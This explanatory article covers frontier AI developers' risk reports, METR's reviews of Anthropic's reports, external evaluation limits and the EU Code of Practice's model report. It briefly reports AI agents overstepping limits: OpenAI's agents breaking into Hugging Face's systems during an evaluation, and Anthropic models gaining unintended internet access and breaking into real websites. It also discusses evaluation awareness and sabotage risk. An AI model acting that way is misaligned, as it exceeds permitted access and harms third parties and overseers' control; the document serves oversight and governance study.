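# Regular safety reports by frontier AI developers, and how far outside evaluation scores can justify releasing a model

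## What safety reports, outside evaluations and ratings are

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish reports on the dangers of their models and the safeguards around them, some because the law requires it and others by choice. Government institutes, non-profit organisations and private firms also test the models, examine the developers' arguments and grade the companies. Both kinds of work bear on deployment, which means putting a model to use. Deployment is external when customers get the model and internal when only the developer's staff and systems use it. Policymakers have to decide whether the reports should be regular and follow a common form, how much weight outside results can carry in a decision to release a model, and whether a good result is ever enough to justify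 release.

### The documents

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document published with a model that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, covers the capability evaluations the company ran before deployment. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer system or whether it cheats on ordinary tasks.

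A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches one. A threshold is the result at which the policy requires a different decision or stronger safeguards, and it has to be defined in detail. For example, in the early 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly assist people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that assistance against what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, includes this definition and compares the frameworks of twelve companies.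 Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting deployment.

A risk report is a recurring document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are, given their capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of its policy. It covered all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk, with conclusions ranging from "very low" for automated research to low "but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. Much of the test evidence came from the system cards. Anthropic added an argument that considered those results together with its security controls and monitoring to reach a conclusion about the remaining risk.

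An incident report describes something that has gone wrong or nearly did. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists deaths, serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity incidents among the events to report, along with potential harms that did not occur. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI published an incident report in August, and METR published its own investigation of the agents' behaviour the same month.

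In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that would accompany a trained model and state its intended uses and measured performance. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. Four more companies joined later, and twelve policies were public by March 2025. Also in 2024, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that developers publish regular transparency reports, like those social media companies publish. Kolt and colleagues proposed a reporting system centred on government that same year. Commercially sensitive details of training would go only to government, while information on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to any developer that contributed its own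 reports.

### Standardised and recurring

Standardising these reports can mean giving them the same contents, the same measures or the same timing, and reports can share one of these without the others.

Reports have common contents when they all cover the same topics under the same headings. Anthropic did this within its February report, where the discussion of each risk category runs from a threat model (an account of how harm could come about) to an overall assessment. But contents can change even between one company's reports. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misaligned models rests on eight claims, up from four in February, and the introduction lists changes to two of the policy's thresholds. A reader comparing the two reports has to work out whether a difference reflects a change in the risk or in the standard used to measure it.

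Readers can compare two companies' numbers only if they come from common measures, meaning the same tests with the same scoring. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models, writes its own benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of November 2026, a single attempt to break the safeguards against help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Such comparisons are rare. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, concedes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that capability evaluations lack technical standards, so assessors design them differently and the results are difficult to compare.

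Common timing means that all developers report for the same period or by the same date. Recurrence alone doesn't ensure this, since two companies could each report twice a year and never describe the same months. Reports can recur with each release, as system cards do, or on a schedule, as Anthropic's risk reports do every three to six months.

If developers have to report only when they release a model, they can use one internally without reporting on it. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before any customer had it. Its August risk report covered an unreleased model that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A rule tied to releases would not have required a report on that model. Reports on a fixed schedule, however, can go out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"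 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models as of 15 July but came out on 5 November. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. They propose periodic checks of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after each major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring of what changes fastest.

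### Four outside judgements

Outsiders pass four kinds of judgement on developers and their models. Common usage runs them together, although they rest on different material.

| Judgement | What the outsider examines | Access it needs | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A model's behaviour in tests | The model, sometimes in a version with fewer safeguards | What the model did under the conditions of the test |
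| External review | The developer's own report | The report, and often the non-public data behind it | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion |
| Audit | The developer's claims and practices, against a standard | Non-public records, systems and staff | Whether the claims are true and the practices meet the standard |
| Rating | The company as a whole | Usually public documents only | How the company stands on the rater's criteria |

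Evaluations vary a good deal in depth. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes three tiers of testing. The first consists of automated tests, which take a few days and give evaluators little confidence that they have seen the most the model can do. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff move to the second tier and add a week or two of manual testing. In the third, which can take several weeks, experts probe the model at length, and the institute may run trials comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute says tight deadlines before a release are a key difficulty, so the depth of a test depends partly on the developer's schedule.

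An external reviewer can reject a developer's argument without running any tests. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In reviewing the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore accept a developer's risk estimate and still dispute whether the developer's policy called for a different response.

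An outside evaluator's access terms cover what it may publish as well as what it may see. For the August review, Anthropic could redact non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Other outsiders have weaker terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish at all.

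Audits cover more than tests do because some dangers lie outside the model. Even good test results don't show whether a thief could copy the model, for example. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also examine internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. They use four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can give. Ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also concern the whole company, but a rater who works from public documents cannot easily tell whether a company lacks a practice or has just not written about it.

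The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions of outside assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work by repeating its tests, examining whether they measure what they are meant to measure, or reviewing the reasoning from results to conclusion. A reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. The assessor needs the developer's documentation and, to repeat tests, a near-identical version of the model. Confirmation is limited because documents describe how safeguards should work, and the safeguards may perform differently under stress. In robustness assessments, the assessor applies its own methods or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would. This requires more hands-on access, and even expert attackers may miss methods that the public finds after release. In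 supplementation, the assessor provides expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity, and does little to judge the developer's claims.

Confirmation thus corresponds roughly to external review, and robustness corresponds roughly to evaluation. The Forum says it does not cover broader auditing. It says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes, and that developers choose when to engage assessors and how deeply. This is the view of the companies being assessed, and its weakness is that a developer who chooses the assessor, timing and scope shapes the result before the assessment starts.

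### How a score could bear on deployment

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a model lacks some dangerous ability or that its safeguards hold. If this result is a sufficient ground for release, it justifies release by itself. If it is a requirement, the developer may not release the model without it, but still has to make the rest of the case. If it is one piece of evidence, it changes the estimate of risk, and other evidence may outweigh it.

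The first two are easy to confuse. In an early version of its safety framework, which METR quotes, OpenAI wrote that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". This made a score of medium or below a requirement for deployment, but not a guarantee of it. OpenAI also assigned the score itself, rather than relying on an outside evaluator.

Thresholds can nonetheless make a score nearly sufficient grounds for release. In the process that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and must add special safeguards and assess the remaining risk only if the model crosses a threshold. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer may stop investigating that danger. A mistakenly low score then does more harm than a mistakenly high one, because nobody goes on to check the safeguards.

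A good score is stronger evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models would rarely get the same score. Such a score, S, multiplies the odds that the model is safe by P(S | safe) / P(S | dangerous). If nearly every dangerous model would also pass, the ratio is close to one and the score is little evidence of safety. Weak elicitation, which means failing to bring out a model's full ability in a test, has this effect. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out as much ability as a determined user might. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can have the same effect. The institute advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

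OpenAI's current practice best fits the role of evidence. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes internal reviews of whether all protections together are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. These reviews use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It is hard to tell from the public record whether outside findings have much influence on such decisions. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. They counted only responses that the company explicitly attributed to the finding, so the 86% would include any faults that developers fixed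 without saying so.

### The main positions

Supporters of compulsory public reports want the law to require companies to disclose, but to leave much of the method to them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's disclosure law along these lines, with government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments did so voluntarily, and each has a framework in its own form. Signing does not commit a company to oppose a law. The Frontier Model Forum similarly presents its account of outside assessments as a description of current practice, not a prescribed standard.

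Brundage and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot earn justified trust through self-reporting, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to see these details, verify the companies' claims and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

Requiring approval before release would give an outside body the power to block a model's release. In 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a version of this in which an independent oversight body would grant licences based partly on testing before deployment.

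Others doubt that current tests can support any of these arrangements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Before February 2025, the AI Security Institute also judged the science too new for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

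## Anthropic's recurring risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic sets the rules for its risk reports in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 introduced the reports in February 2026, and the company revised the policy four more times by July. METR began reviewing Anthropic's arguments with a pilot in 2025. In one review, METR accepted the company's conclusion but found that the report did not support it.

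### What the policy requires

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models and activities as of a coverage date, which can fall up to 30 days before publication. It must include every model the public can use on that date, but an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model the company runs for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test automatically.

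If Anthropic releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than its predecessors. This second requirement partly covers internal use, which rules tied to releases miss, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself determines that the risks are significantly greater.

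For each model, Anthropic has to present its evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, list the safeguards and discuss how well they work. It then estimates the remaining risk from each threat and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also disclose where its practice departed from what the previous report described, and reconsider any decisions it has made since then to use new models internally. A system card for a single release has no built-in check on earlier statements.

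Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide what it means for development and deployment. They send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect board members, only after making these decisions. The board and the Trust have to give their approval only when the decision to proceed depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

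The company may redact the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. It must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and any of them can object if the public version is misleading.

Anthropic's policy requires external review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that outside readers could not judge its conclusions. On the web page listing its voluntary commitments, however, Anthropic (2026) describes its risk reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", which suggests a more general obligation than the policy contains.

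A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the pace means making two ordinary years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), so a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of this, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress.

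In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company reasoned that the trend might well continue rather than accelerate. This choice also affects outside scrutiny, because review is not compulsory for a model below the threshold.

On 29 April, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust the right to request reviews that the policy does not require, receive regular briefings, and approve or refuse the reviewers Anthropic selects, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Their organisation's survival should not depend on keeping AI companies as clients. But reviews that the Trust requests can stay private.

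Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive has usually approved the report by then, so the comments can arrive after the decision they concern. The policy describes earlier review as a goal and a possible future requirement.

### A weaker promise to pause

In earlier versions of the policy, such as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised that, regardless of what competitors did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this promise with narrower commitments and added the risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

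Under the current text, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make such an argument, and Anthropic must wait until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

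The company justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful one stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

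This argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and would not follow a pause. The new commitments still require Anthropic to wait when it is clearly ahead, but the company concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in any other circumstances, though it does not require the company to do so.

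GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new version with reservations in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It values the reports and the roadmap for the information they make public, but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. It worries most that other developers will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. It thinks that whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how those developers react.

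Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy depends on trust. It replaces the old policy's list of required safeguards with a call for a "strong argument", and Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Under version 3, therefore, no test score from Anthropic or an outsider settles whether to release a model. Company officers weigh the evidence and explain their decision, so it is important that someone outside the company checks the explanation.

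### METR's first two reviews

The pilot report covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) based its argument mainly on Claude Opus 4. It excluded most of what it had learned since that model's release, so that the same analysis could apply to later models with similar abilities. It concluded that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

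For its October 2025 review, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials. It agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment but cautioned that it had taken many of the company's statements on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. METR also wanted outsiders to do their own risk assessments, using their own threat models, because a reviewer who only checks a developer's claims may miss dangers the developer has not considered.

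The second review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy at the time required a detailed argument about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but its tests had become hard to interpret. The company said that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It had therefore promised to write sabotage reports for all new models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

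METR saw more material this time, including the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). It wrote two versions of its review, one of the report Anthropic published on 11 February and one of a revised document METR received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised document. Anthropic could therefore correct its argument before METR published, and METR described the differences between the two versions of its review in an appendix.

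METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several supporting claims weak and based some of its confidence on customers having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had left most such evidence out of the pilot report because an argument that depends on experience with one released model is hard to apply to the next.

### The review of May 2026

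In one chapter of its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. AI systems that could do the work of large research teams might speed up dangerous fields, such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic also considered the risk low in other fields, because it treated AI research as an early indicator for them.

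The evidence for the first step was thin. Models already scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that further progress would hardly show. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low.

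Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify and then reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." In correspondence with METR, however, the company disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". The accurate summary was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

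METR also objected that Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, and that these employees may have felt more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though nothing in them suggested strong pressure. Anthropic told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the answers to decide whether the model needed a higher level of safeguards, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these minor faults. It gave more weight to its own earlier finding that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, a problem that better wording would not fix.

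METR also found two gaps in the argument that would have remained even with a perfect survey. First, Anthropic had assumed that automated AI research would become dangerous before automated research in other fields. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of models with human experts across several sciences. Second, Anthropic could be wrong about the risk even if it was right that Opus 4.6 was far from full automation, because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. Progress could become dangerously fast if models ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction.

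METR rated the reasoning behind each main claim separately from the claim itself:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model through automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
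| The same would be true if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low because it had evidence that the report lacked. Anthropic had privately shared further details, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made, which lowered METR's estimate of the risk. These details were not enough on their own, so METR also relied on its own measurements of the model and on the fact that after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

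A report can be correct that the risk is very low without supporting that conclusion. Its evidence supports the conclusion if it would probably have looked different had the risk been high. The survey did not meet that standard, because employees could have given the same answers about a considerably more dangerous model. The likelihood ratio described earlier, P(S | safe) / P(S | dangerous), was therefore not far above one. Months of public use are better evidence, because someone would probably have noticed and reported it if the model could automate a whole field.

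However, that evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have justified the release. It is also of little use in judging the next model. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and said it did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model Anthropic had developed by then. A developer that reaches the right conclusion through a weak method may use that method again on a model for which the conclusion is wrong.

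To make the survey more informative, METR suggested offering an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%, or letting employees write in any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. Outside the survey, it wanted Anthropic to track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient its algorithms were becoming and how much it spent on AI research.

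The review took nine weeks, from its official start on 6 March to publication on 8 May. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March, a draft in mid-April and two final versions on 27 April. The second version omits the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also omits a smaller complaint, that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question. METR directs readers to the first version, which records the report as Anthropic submitted it.

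Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review and a general right to veto its publication. It made no redactions and let METR publish its criticism. If Anthropic had blocked the review, readers might not have learned of it, although METR was free to say that a review was under way. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

### The August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest the policy allowed. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) connects to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low"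 but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. By contrast, METR's May review had found a conclusion in the February report stronger than the evidence behind it.

The new report also addressed one of METR's objections from May. Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This estimate directly addresses the possibility that AI could accelerate research without fully automating it, though it is the company's own judgement. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research but was less confident in it because its best task-based tests had saturated.

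The thresholds had changed between the reports. The one for novel chemical and biological weapons had previously covered models that could "significantly help" well-resourced attackers. Since May it has covered only models that can substitute for the scarce experts such attackers would otherwise need to recruit. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found that its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) considers the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger but worries that it ignores other routes to a weapon. He expects companies to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and argues that they should sometimes keep the original despite the drawbacks.

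Outside reviewers have also questioned how Anthropic tests for this threshold. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's finding on chemical and biological risk for Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that the newest automated test it knew of dated from the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

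Mowshowitz had doubted the value of recurring risk reports, but this one changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. He still found much of the argument unconvincing. For example, Anthropic maintained that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to cause serious harm, but he pointed out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a retrospective review, which it began after the events at OpenAI.

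Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and was asked whether the report omitted or misrepresented anything. Its review included the criticisms that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was important for judging the model's alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them. The review was not independent, since Anthropic trained the model and the report was about that model and related models.

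The August report also corrected the February one. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used another Claude model to search the contractors' messages, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Employees read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

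Anthropic nevertheless changed its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It acknowledged that the first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that other such problems were now more likely to exist. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it. METR had not examined the chemical and biological chapters of the February report. Even if it had, a reviewer working from a company's documents and answers would have had little chance of finding a fault the company had not noticed.

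## The model report under the European Union's Code of Practice

Anthropic writes the rules for its risk reports and can change them. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that put the most capable models on the market, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet those duties. A company files the Code's main document, the Safety and Security Model Report, with the European Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

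### Which models and companies the Code covers

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. A systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can contest this presumption, and the Commission can classify models below this threshold as having systemic risk.

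Companies must test these models, reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act largely leaves open how they do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that fill in the detail. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. Other companies can show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

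Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. Google signed with reservations, including a worry that the rules could expose trade secrets. In July 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far. Also that month, Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to prove compliance in another way.

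### What the report must contain

A company that has signed the Code must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the company decided to go ahead, but it need not include the full test results. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees those results. The Code never requires a company to wait for the Office's approval before releasing a model.

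The report first describes the model's architecture, training, available versions, and uses, including any role in developing other models. The company must also state how it intends the model to behave and provide the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

The next part covers the four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory must also look for other risks. For each risk, it works out how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either a number or a word such as "moderate".

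The company must report all test results that bear on these risks, explain how it brought out the model's abilities, and compare the scores with human performance where it can. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. A reader with these samples might notice that a model scored badly because it refused to answer or the software failed, rather than because it lacked the ability.

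The report then describes the safeguards and their limitations, the security measures, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

### How a company justifies the remaining risk

A signatory may release a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. To decide this, it divides each of the four main risks into tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory then explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

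A company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail. Suppose it starts a new tier at a score of 60% on a hacking test, and its model scores 50%. If better elicitation could plausibly add 15 points, the 10-point margin is too small for the company to treat the model as safely below the tier.

In the report, the company must name foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators' findings influenced it. The AI Office should therefore receive an explanation that is usually missing from the public record, according to the Belfer Center's review.

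If the risk is not acceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But each company chooses its own tiers and margins, so the reports cover the same topics without using a common measure of risk. Two companies could both follow the Code while accepting quite different levels of risk. A test score helps to place a model in a tier, but the company still has to argue that the risk at that tier is acceptable.

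### When the report must change

A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a near miss, or the discovery that its tests were inaccurate. If the company plans a change that would undermine the justification, it must finish the new assessment and report before customers get the changed model.

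For its most capable models on the market, the company must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Each update includes a log of what changed and why, which makes it easier to tell a change in risk from a change in method.

The six-month limit matches the longest interval Anthropic allows between its risk reports. But the Code's schedule is tied to models on the market, so a company need not file a separate report on a model it uses only internally. The Office may still learn the outline of such a model, because each report must describe how the company's more advanced models may differ from its current ones.

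### Outside evaluators and their access

Before release, signatories must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control.

An evaluator can be independent of a company that pays it, but may not be if the company controls the findings. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Google DeepMind paid outside testers for their time and let them choose their methods, but that DeepMind's own experts then rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. The Code requires companies to attach evaluators' reports only if such reports exist. Under an arrangement like DeepMind's, the AI Office might receive only the company's account of what the testers found.

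The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This exemption also removes the duty to publish a summary of the report.

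The exemption makes sense for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But a model released before the Code's publication can also serve as the reference, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. That reference model need not have gone through the Code's assessment, so outsiders may never have tested it or the new model. In such cases, a low benchmark score comes closest to justifying release on its own. If the score is low because of weak elicitation, the exemption removes the outside check most likely to reveal the mistake.

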